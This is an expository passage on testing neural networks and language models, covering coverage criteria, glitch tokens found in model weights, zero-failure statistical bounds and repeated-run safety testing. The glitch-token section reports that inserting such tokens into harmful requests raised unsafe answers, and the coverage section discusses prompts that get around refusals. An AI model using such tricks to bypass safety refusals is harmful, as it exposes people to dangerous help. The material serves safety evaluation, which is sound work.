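All of these criteria except NLC define a list of cells and require at least one test in each. Software engineers studied long ago whether covering every cell finds more failures than choosing inputs at random. Suppose inputs in use fall into each of 100 cells equally often, and a tester can run 100 tests.

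If one cell always fails and the others never do, one test per cell is certain to find the failure. Each random test has a 99 percent chance of missing the bad cell, so 100 random tests have a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent, chance of finding it. If instead every cell fails for 1 percent of its inputs, both methods have a 63 percent chance of finding a failure, so spreading the tests across cells doesn't help.

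More generally, suppose there are n equally common cells and cell i fails at rate pᵢ. One test per cell finds no failure with probability

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

while n random tests find none with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the average of the rates. For a given average, the product is largest when all the rates are equal. One test per cell is therefore never worse than random testing under these assumptions, and it is better whenever the rates differ.

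How much better depends on how much of its cell the failure fills. If only one of the 100 cells contains failures, the chances of finding one are:

| Share of the bad cell's inputs that fail | One test per cell | 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.995% |

Spreading tests across cells makes them almost no more likely to find a failure that affects only a few inputs in its cell. For spreading to help, a tester would need a cell that contains almost only failures, and it is hard to draw one without already knowing what the failures look like.

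If some cells are much more common than others, one test per cell can be worse than the same number of random tests. Suppose one cell accounts for 90 percent of use and fails for 10 percent of its inputs, while the other 99 never fail. One test per cell has a 10 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with 99.99 percent for 100 random tests. But if a cell always fails and accounts for only one in a million inputs, one test per cell is certain to find the failure, while 100 random tests have a chance of about one in 10,000. Testing by cells is therefore most useful for failures that are rare in use but occur throughout a recognisable cell.

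Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984). Their simulations suggested that random testing may often find more failures for the same effort. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing is better only when testers draw the cells narrowly around the faults they expect, and inputs in those cells have a good chance of failing. Testers can also estimate the probability of failure from random tests drawn from real use, but not from a coverage score.

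Neuron criteria fit this analysis only roughly, because their cells overlap. Each input lands in a cell for every neuron, so a tester can't choose one cell without also choosing many others. There is also no obvious reason why the inputs that put a particular neuron in its seventh section should fail together.

### Whether higher coverage finds more errors

DeepXplore and similar tools found many errors, but they also searched for errors directly. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, argues that this search probably explains why they found so many. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong, occurred throughout the finely divided cells that coverage criteria define, while natural examples were very sparse.

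If nearly every cell contains adversarial examples, covering more cells gains little, much as when all cells fail at similar rates. A tester would do as well by searching one cell thoroughly. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier finding that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones, which calculate which small changes to an input will most increase the network's error.

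Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between coverage and test quality on a larger scale. They took two standard gradient-based attacks and added a term that favours even activity across a layer's neurons. They varied the weight of this term to produce altered images with higher or lower coverage. They made 2,095 test sets for eight networks that classify handwritten digits, classify small photographs, or choose a steering angle from a driving scene. The networks range in size from 478 to 563,210 neurons.

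For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and each of three qualities of a test set. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and they called 0.7 or more strong. Each quality has 64 results. They measured naturalness on only four networks, because it makes little sense for digits, but they measured it in two ways.

| Quality of the test set | Strongly better with higher coverage | Worse with higher coverage |
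|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Coverage had no consistent relationship with errors. The correlations differed in sign even between similar networks, and they averaged between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected, a stronger claim than these figures support.

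Their method also makes a negative relationship more likely. As they raised the weight of the coverage term from 0 to 100,000, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65 to 35 percent, because the attack had to optimize for coverage as well. That is a good reason not to make coverage a goal when generating tests, but it doesn't show whether collected sets of ordinary images find more or fewer errors when their coverage is higher.

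The evidence is clearer that test inputs can become less natural as coverage rises. In one comparison, neuron coverage rose from 29 to 33 percent between two test sets, while a standard measure of distance from the original images rose from 0.10 to 2.96, and the second set was visibly more distorted. DeepXplore and DeepTest, another coverage-guided tool, turned many driving scenes completely white but kept the original labels. An error on such an image is weak evidence of how the network will behave on a road.

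The average correlation between coverage and the balance of answers was slightly positive, so the table alone doesn't support the claim that higher coverage skews the answers. But a separate experiment showed how it can happen. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified pictures of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40 percent. The network then classified 45 percent of the altered pictures as an 8. Pictures of an 8 switch on more neurons than pictures of other digits, so making a picture look more like an 8 is an easy way to increase coverage.

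### The case for a criterion without thresholds

Yuan, Pang and Wang blamed the design of earlier criteria for the doubts about coverage. Thresholds and sections discard information about a neuron's exact output, and most criteria ignore how neurons work together. They listed eight requirements, such as describing continuous outputs precisely and needing no manual settings, and designed a criterion called NLC to meet all of them. In their experiments, NLC tracked the diversity of test sets better than other criteria did, and using it to guide changes to test inputs exposed more varied errors.

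Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, consider the experiment on guiding changes well designed but dispute that NLC measures coverage. Adding tests should never reduce coverage, because the earlier tests have still been run, but it can reduce NLC. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

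To avoid this, NLC ignores any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If they come last, it stays at 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 percent, and that one layer can contribute nearly all of a network's score.

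Kim and colleagues also object to how the criteria were compared. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images must have higher coverage than any number of noisy copies of 100 images, and that a set of adversarial examples must have higher coverage than the ordinary test set, then counted how often each criterion gave the assumed order. Kim and colleagues reply that a network may process noisy copies very differently even if people can hardly tell them apart. They also argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only unusual cases might reveal many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested.

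NLC may therefore help testers generate tests, but they can't use it to decide when to stop, because they can't tell whether a score of 6.8, for example, represents high or low coverage.

### Coverage in language models

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on language models: neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, the two versions of NLC, and causal coverage. Causal coverage is the share of connections between neurons where the tests reveal a statistical effect of one neuron on the other. The published results are mainly for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and a Llama model (7 billion). The models performed four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and two writing tasks, translation and summarisation.

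Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over all the tokens in a text. This makes the calculation manageable but hides brief activity. If a neuron outputs 10 at one token and zero at 99 others, its average is 0.1, which is below every threshold they used.

#### Erroneous and merely noisy texts

One experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. It started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of them. In the noisy version, small changes to letters or words left the model's answer unchanged, while in the erroneous version similar changes made the answer wrong. The experiment then added each version to the original texts and measured how much coverage rose.

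Noisy and erroneous texts raised the coverage score by almost the same amount. The average increase over the 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type in Ren and colleagues' table was about 0.046 with noisy texts and 0.048 with erroneous ones. They put the difference at 0.32 percent in their summary and 0.28 percent in the main text. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 cases, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to help a tester recognise a set of tests that reveals errors.

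This weakens some earlier evidence in favour of coverage. Several studies showed that adding adversarial examples to a test set increases coverage, and took this as a sign that coverage responds to faults. But adding new inputs of any kind may account for almost all of the increase.

Boundary coverage measures whether neurons take values outside the range seen in training, but such values were normal for these models, which makes the criterion less useful for finding abnormal behaviour. The original texts, which the models classified correctly, pushed 45 to 50 percent of neurons above their expected maximum. One reason may be that Ren and colleagues set the ranges from a limited sample, because running all of a large model's training text through it again would take too much compute.

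#### Diversity

The criteria did better at recognising varied test sets. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small part of them. They expected the original set to have the highest coverage, then a very large set of altered copies, then a smaller set of copies. For the classification tasks, 26 of 33 configurations gave this order, compared with the five or six expected by chance. With the writing tasks included, the results list 44 successes out of 55 configurations (the paper gives the total as 56).

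The design follows that of Yuan and colleagues, so Kim and colleagues' objection that the expected order is an assumption applies here too. But that order seems more reasonable as a test of diversity than of fault-finding. Most of the failures involved either NLC or neuron coverage with a threshold so low that scores were already close to 100 percent.

A second comparison varied the balance of categories, using 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. The rise from 2,500 to 5,000 texts is nearly automatic, because adding texts can't reduce coverage for most of the criteria. The further rise from one category to two is more informative, because the number of texts stayed the same.

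A tester could therefore use coverage to notice that a test set is repetitive or leaves out a category. Counting labels is simpler for categories that have them, so coverage would be more useful for unlabelled inputs.

#### Generating new tests

Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for errors. The program started with 1,000 texts and made 10,000 altered ones:

1. Pick a text from the queue and alter it, for example by replacing a word with a synonym.
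2. If the model now gives a wrong answer, save the altered text as an error.
3. If the answer is still right but coverage has increased, add the altered text to the queue so that the program can alter it further.
4. Otherwise, discard it.

| Guidance | Errors in 10,000 altered texts |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
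| All three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than random changes did, which could easily be due to chance. All three criteria together raised the share of errors from 15.89 to 20.45 percent. The abstract gives this gain as 4.56 percent, which matches the difference in percentage points, but the introduction gives it as 3.35 percent without explanation.

The combined criteria found 29 percent more errors than 10,000 random changes did. A tester could expect to find the same number with about 12,900 random changes. Whether the guided search is faster depends on how long it takes to measure coverage. The search took about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for writing tasks, but Ren and colleagues did not publish the time for random changes.

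For translation and summarisation, the experiments measured how far the model's output moved from reference texts. The quality score fell by 7.11 percent with random changes and by 10.65 percent with changes guided by all three criteria. This is weaker evidence because the guided search may have damaged the input texts more, and a model can't be expected to translate a damaged sentence correctly.

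All of these models are small and old by current standards. Ren and colleagues found similar results in models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters, but most people now use much larger models.

### Counting safety-related directions instead of neurons

The most concerning failures of a language model often depend on the meaning of a request. For instance, a developer may want to know whether any wording leads the model to give harmful help it should refuse. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that neuron coverage is a poor fit for this because any change of subject activates different neurons. A tester could increase coverage with a recipe and a poem without testing whether the model refuses harmful requests.

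Their alternative, Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, measures coverage along a small number of directions in the model's internal values:

1. Collect a small set of harmful requests that covers the types of harm under test. This is the calibration set.
2. Run them through the model and record the list of numbers at a chosen layer for each request.
3. Subtract the average list, then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the n directions in which the lists vary most.
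4. For each test prompt, calculate how far its own list extends along each direction.

If h(x) is the list for prompt x, μ is the average for the calibration set and vⱼ is direction j, the last step computes

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In a model with thousands of numbers per layer, this reduces each prompt to n values. Three of the six criteria then measure how well the test prompts cover each direction separately, and the other three measure how well they cover combinations of directions.

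Wei and colleagues wanted the scores to increase when a test set contains prompts that can get around a model's refusals, but not when it contains harmless prompts or rewordings of the same request. They report that their criteria did this across several models and safety benchmarks, while neuron-level criteria did not distinguish these cases. The scores also responded to the variety of harms in a test set. The criteria also helped to decide which test sets to run first and which prompts to select for testing.

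This is closer to the conditions under which Hamlet and Taylor found that testing by cells helps, because the directions come from the kind of failure the tester expects. But a type of harm that is missing from the calibration set may have no direction of its own, so a test set could omit it and still get a high score. The directions are also those in which the calibration requests differ most, and these differences may reflect topic or style more than harm.

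The experiments mainly show that the criteria can recognise prompts that researchers already knew were effective. They don't show that a model which passes a high-scoring test set is less likely to fail on new kinds of request. To show that, researchers would have to choose some test sets by coverage and others of the same size at random, then compare how many previously unknown failures each reveals.

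## Glitch tokens: failures found by inspecting weights

A language model's vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appeared in its training text. These "glitch tokens" can make the model produce nonsense. Developers can find many of them by inspecting the model's weights, without waiting for a prompt to fail.

### Strings that models could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found such tokens by accident, as they report in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They were studying the embedding vectors of OpenAI's GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an independent model with the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token's embedding vector is the list of numbers that the model first looks up for it. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the researchers sorted the vectors into clusters and looked for the token nearest the centre of each cluster.

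They expected typical members of each cluster, but the same few odd strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (the leading space is part of the token). Many of these strings had vectors unusually close to the average of all the vectors. In GPT-J, the vector for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from that average, while the mean distance for all tokens is 1.003.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute", and when they asked it to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it returned "182". A version of GPT-3 gave stranger answers, including evasions, insults and, for " guiActiveUn", "You are a banana." The answers often changed between runs, even at a setting that should always give the same output. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding differences changed which one the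 model produced. By mid-February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 model still behaved this way.

Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain these failures. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) showed three models examples of strings being repeated, then gave them a new string to repeat.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated (of 85) | English words repeated (of 100) | Nonsense strings repeated (of 100) |
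|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

The nonsense strings were random letters and digits, which a model processes as short, common tokens. GPT-J repeated all of the strings but only a fifth of the glitch tokens.

### Why training missed these tokens

Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before they train the model, and often use different text for the two steps. The most common method for building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A username that appears often enough in the text used to build the vocabulary therefore gets its own token.

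GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL" (Willison, 2023). The token may come from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards. Other glitch tokens seem to come from online shops or game logs. If developers leave such pages out of the training text, the tokens stay in the vocabulary but rarely appear in training.

Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. The procedure had to create " TheNitrome" before it could create " TheNitromeFan", and the shorter token remains even though the longer one almost always replaces it. A single document can be enough to create a token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to one document that repeats placeholder text to illustrate long variable names in Java.

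In most models, a training step adjusts only the input vectors of tokens that occur in the current text. If a token never occurs in the training text, its vector stays near its random starting value, unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If each step removes 0.003 percent of the vector's length, about 5 percent of the original length is left after 100,000 steps. Either way, the rest of the network has not been trained to use that vector. A user can still type the token's string, so inference can reach an input that training almost never visited.

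Comparisons between models support this explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same text used to build its vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 glitch tokens in it. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, which uses nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on different text.

### From the weights to a list of suspects

Land and Bartolo look for under-trained tokens in three steps:

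1. **Remove tokens that can't be tested this way.** Convert each token to text, then convert the text back to tokens. If the result is different, ordinary text never produces the original token. Leave out these unreachable tokens, as well as any that contain only part of a character.
2. **Rank the rest by their vectors.** If the model has separate vectors for reading and writing tokens, the shortest input vectors are the most suspicious. If it uses the same vectors for both, compare each one with the average vector of tokens that are known to be unused.
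3. **Confirm with prompts.** Take the most suspicious 2 percent and run prompts that would normally make the model repeat the token. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1 percent in every prompt.

The comparison in step 2 works because training also teaches the model which tokens not to write. At every position, it lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next. An unused token is never the right answer, so training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in much the same direction. For a token with vector e and an average unused vector u, the measure is

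distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| × |u|),

where |e| and |u| are the lengths of the vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the ranking with the number of times each token occurred. The ranking matched the counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 failures. The top 2 percent of the ranking, or 993 tokens, contained 175 of them (the results table lists 178). Testing only those tokens would therefore have found 92 percent of the failures, whereas 993 randomly chosen tokens would contain about four failures on average.

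### How many tokens fail

Land and Bartolo applied the method to 24 models and found glitch tokens in all of them, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed among those tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 of 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 of 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 of 993 | 0.02% |
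| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 of 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 32 of 639 | 0.10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 of 2,540 | 0.36% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 of 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 of 2,966 | 1.62% |

The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low. More than four-fifths of its suspect tokens failed, so many more failures may lie just below the 2 percent cut-off.

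The method needs access to the weights, but a public vocabulary is sometimes enough to find candidate glitch tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary that several open models share, so Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI models on tokens that had failed in the open models. Every OpenAI model they tested from before GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens.

Glitch tokens also occur in newer models. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) reports that the two models mistook the token " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression. For *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens (6.8 percent) and failed at least one of the three tasks on 29,451 (11.9 percent). For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were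 8.3 and 13.8 percent. *GlitchPatch* also states that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but cites only online forum posts as evidence for these two.

Tang and colleagues use a much broader definition, so their higher percentages don't show that the problem has grown. In their repetition task, one wrong byte in a single answer counts as a failure. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B fails on 7.8 percent of its vocabulary, compared with 0.36 percent for Llama 3 70B under Land and Bartolo's narrower test.

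Some of these failures affect ordinary tasks. In one example, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", which contains a glitch token, as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 percent of them. When the researchers replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text, the rate fell to 6.1 percent. Since the text was identical, the glitch tokens must have caused much of the difference.

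Such replacements repaired 85 percent of glitch tokens on average, without any change to the model. Removing the merge rules that create glitch tokens worked worse, because other tokens depend on those rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, after the rule for "rastructure" was removed, the tokenizer could no longer form the normal token "Infrastructure", and the model failed on that word.

Most users rarely type glitch tokens, so these tokens may add little to a chatbot's overall failure probability. The risk is higher for systems that read program code or product databases, where such strings are more common, and for any system that an attacker can send text to.

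### Testing every token, pair and triple

Checking every token is easy. Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens into prompts asking GPT-3 to repeat them, which left a few thousand suspect tokens. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, and 374 still caused problems. They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird". The other 241 were mostly fragments that the models completed, such as "bsite", which became "website".

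But the number of combinations grows quickly with length. The times below assume one prompt per combination and a thousand prompts per second.

| Sequence | With 50,257 tokens | Time | With 248,320 tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 50,257 | 50 seconds | 248,320 | 4 minutes |
| Pairs | 2.5 billion | 29 days | 62 billion | 2 years |
| Triples | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4,000 years | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 485,000 years |

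Some of these combinations never occur in ordinary text because the tokenizer would merge them, but excluding them makes little difference to how much can be tested. For a small vocabulary, a developer could test all pairs with a lot of compute, but not all triples.

Knowing the cause of the failures makes the search much smaller. If a tester assumes that a pair fails only when it contains one of the 374 problematic tokens, there are about 37 million pairs to check, which would take ten hours instead of 29 days.

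That assumption could miss tokens that cause trouble only in pairs. Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens only with tokens that had passed all three tasks, but they also tested neighbouring pairs. Ignoring the pair results lowered the share of repaired tokens in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.5 to 81.7 percent. This suggests that some combinations of normal tokens work worse than others. They tested only the pairs that came up in possible replacements.

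Even testing every token individually covers very few of the possible prompts. Such a test tries each token in only one or a few fixed requests, and a token that passes may still fail in a different sentence.

### Failures without this signature

Inspecting the weights works here because researchers know how the failure arises and what trace it leaves, though the trace varies between models. Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens close to the average vector in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, but unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL, where a search near the average would have missed them. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so Land and Bartolo could not rely on short input vectors to find its under-trained tokens.

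Wu (2026, *GlitchMiner*) notes that methods based on patterns in the vectors can miss tokens that don't fit those patterns. GlitchMiner instead searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain about what comes next, so it depends on the model's behaviour rather than on a particular pattern in the weights.

A search for under-trained tokens would miss some other problems. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports groups of ethically concerning words in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and these words seem to have occurred too often in training. A model that gives dangerous advice only in response to one particular sentence of common words need not have any unusual token vectors.

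## What failure-free test runs show about a deployed assistant

If a failure can't be detected in the weights, developers have to look for it by running prompts. If every prompt passes, the result limits how often the model is likely to fail in use, but doesn't prove that it never will. The limit is the same whether the network has eight possible patterns or 10^710,000.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose an assistant fails on a share p of the requests it receives. A tester draws n requests at random from the same mix and runs them independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. We can look for the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

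1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an assistant's failure probability were 3/n or higher, it would pass n tests without a failure at most about 5 percent of the time. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

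The rule is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. After 300 operations without a certain injury, a surgeon can claim that the risk is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

The number of states does not affect this calculation. If the failing states together account for one request in 1,000, each random test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting one of them, whether there is one such state or 10^1,000. About 3,000 tests would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. This is the main argument against the claim that low coverage makes testing worthless.

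The two approaches give very different bounds for the mixture-of-experts models. Their missing mass gave an upper bound of at least 42 percent on the probability of an undiscovered failure. If the 7.18 million tokens had been independent and had all passed, the 3/n bound would be about 0.00004 percent. The missing-mass bound is much higher because it treats every unvisited route as a possible failure, while the 3/n bound reflects the fact that most of the test tokens were on new routes when they passed.

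The true failure probability may be far below 3/n, so treating this limit as an estimate is a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits gives an even more pessimistic result. Suppose a tester checks 100,000 answers for 20 types of failure and finds none. The limit for each type is 3 in 100,000, and the 20 limits add up to 60 in 100,000. But no answer failed in any way, so the limit for all types together is still 3 in 100,000.

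### Clean tests at the scale of public use

Whether a limit of 3/n is reassuring depends on how many requests the assistant receives. The table assumes a billion a day.

| Clean tests | Limit on the failure probability | Failures a day that this allows | Chance that this many tests reveal a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 | 1% |
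| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 | 63% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 100 | 95% |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 | almost 100% |

If an assistant handles a billion requests a day, a failure with a probability of one in 10 million would occur about 100 times a day, yet 100,000 tests would have only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. If all 100,000 tests passed, the developer could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that there would be no more than about 30,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would have to run about three days' worth of requests, check every answer and find no failures.

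In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity after release. Their experiments generated roughly a billion tokens from a small story-writing model, an amount they estimate Google's Gemini models process in about a second.

A hundred wrong cooking times a day may be acceptable, but a hundred answers that help somebody build a weapon are not. The 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't account for how serious each failure is, so developers have to decide separately how rare each kind needs to be.

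### Earlier limits for aircraft and reactor software

Engineers who certify safety-critical software ran into this problem decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that software fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If the software processes K inputs per hour for t hours and fails on each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure is

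1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

At ten inputs per second, a flight involves 360,000 inputs, so p can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Software that just met the requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the software meets the requirement would require running it about three times as long without a failure.

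Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second, and slower systems usually take longer to process each input. A provider can test a chatbot faster by running many separate requests in parallel, but users can also send many requests in parallel.

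Fixing faults doesn't remove the problem, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to encounter the 23rd fault. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

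A fix can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini consider what a tester can conclude from failure-free running since the last fix. This matters even more for language models, because further training can change every weight in the network, and failure-free results from before the change then belong to a different system.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how long failure-free running should be expected to continue. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees no failures for a time t₀, the probability of no failure during a further time t is

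t₀ / (t + t₀).

This is one half when t equals t₀. The same reasoning suggests that, after 100,000 failure-free tests, there is an even chance that the first failure will come within the next 100,000 requests. An assistant that handles a billion requests a day receives that many in less than nine seconds.

An observer who had good reasons before testing to expect a low failure rate can claim more. But if the goal is a typical time to failure of a million hours and the tests last only a thousand, nearly all of the confidence has to come from those reasons. For ordinary engineering products, the reasons Littlewood and Strigini mention are experience with similar designs, simplicity and small changes between versions. A formal proof can also help, as with the ACAS Xu networks, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

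According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability through this kind of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explain that the limit on what testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They reject some people's reading of the 1993 work as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

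They add that cheaper computing has made much larger test programmes feasible, so other doubts now matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the method for judging results are trustworthy. For assistants, the judge is often another language model. If it detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a certain type of failure, no number of clean tests can bound how often that type occurs.

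### Running the same prompt a hundred times

An assistant can answer the same prompt differently each time because it normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, although rounding differences can still change the answer. If a prompt leads to a failure 2 percent of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 6 percent in three runs and 87 percent in 100 runs.

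Broadwater compared the two approaches on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026).

1. The test set has about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH. The categories include fraud, privacy violations and weapons.
2. To imitate an ordinary benchmark, Broadwater ran each prompt three times at temperature 0. A safe answer scored 1, an answer that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request scored 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scored 0.
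3. He then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. This time, any answer that wasn't both safe and coherent counted as a failure.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged all the answers. Broadwater gives the most detail for two of the models at temperature 0.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with 3 runs per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
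| Failures with 100 runs per prompt | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| of which harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| of which no clear refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| of which incoherent | 6.1% | 0% |

The benchmark-style scores are nearly equal, but Gemma failed 2.5 times as often in the longer test. This ratio depends heavily on the definition of failure. It is 4.3 if only harmful answers count, and 11.4 if unclear refusals also count but incoherent answers don't. The judge also failed safe answers to harmful requests if they didn't explicitly refuse.

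Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide large differences between models. But the number of runs can't fully explain the gap between the two tests' results, because more runs make an average more precise without systematically lowering it. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, the answers in the longer test would average about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, well below the 0.989 and 0.978 reported for the short test. The short test had about 270 answers per model, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, and something else probably differed between the two tests.

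In all four models, the longer test found failures on a larger share of prompts than the short test did, as we would expect with more attempts. Broadwater found that the estimates became fairly stable after 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Raising the temperature made little difference for three models, but GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8 percent to 3 percent. The extra runs are cheap. Broadwater estimates that testing 225 prompts costs about $0.95 per model with 50 runs per prompt, compared with $0.06 with three.

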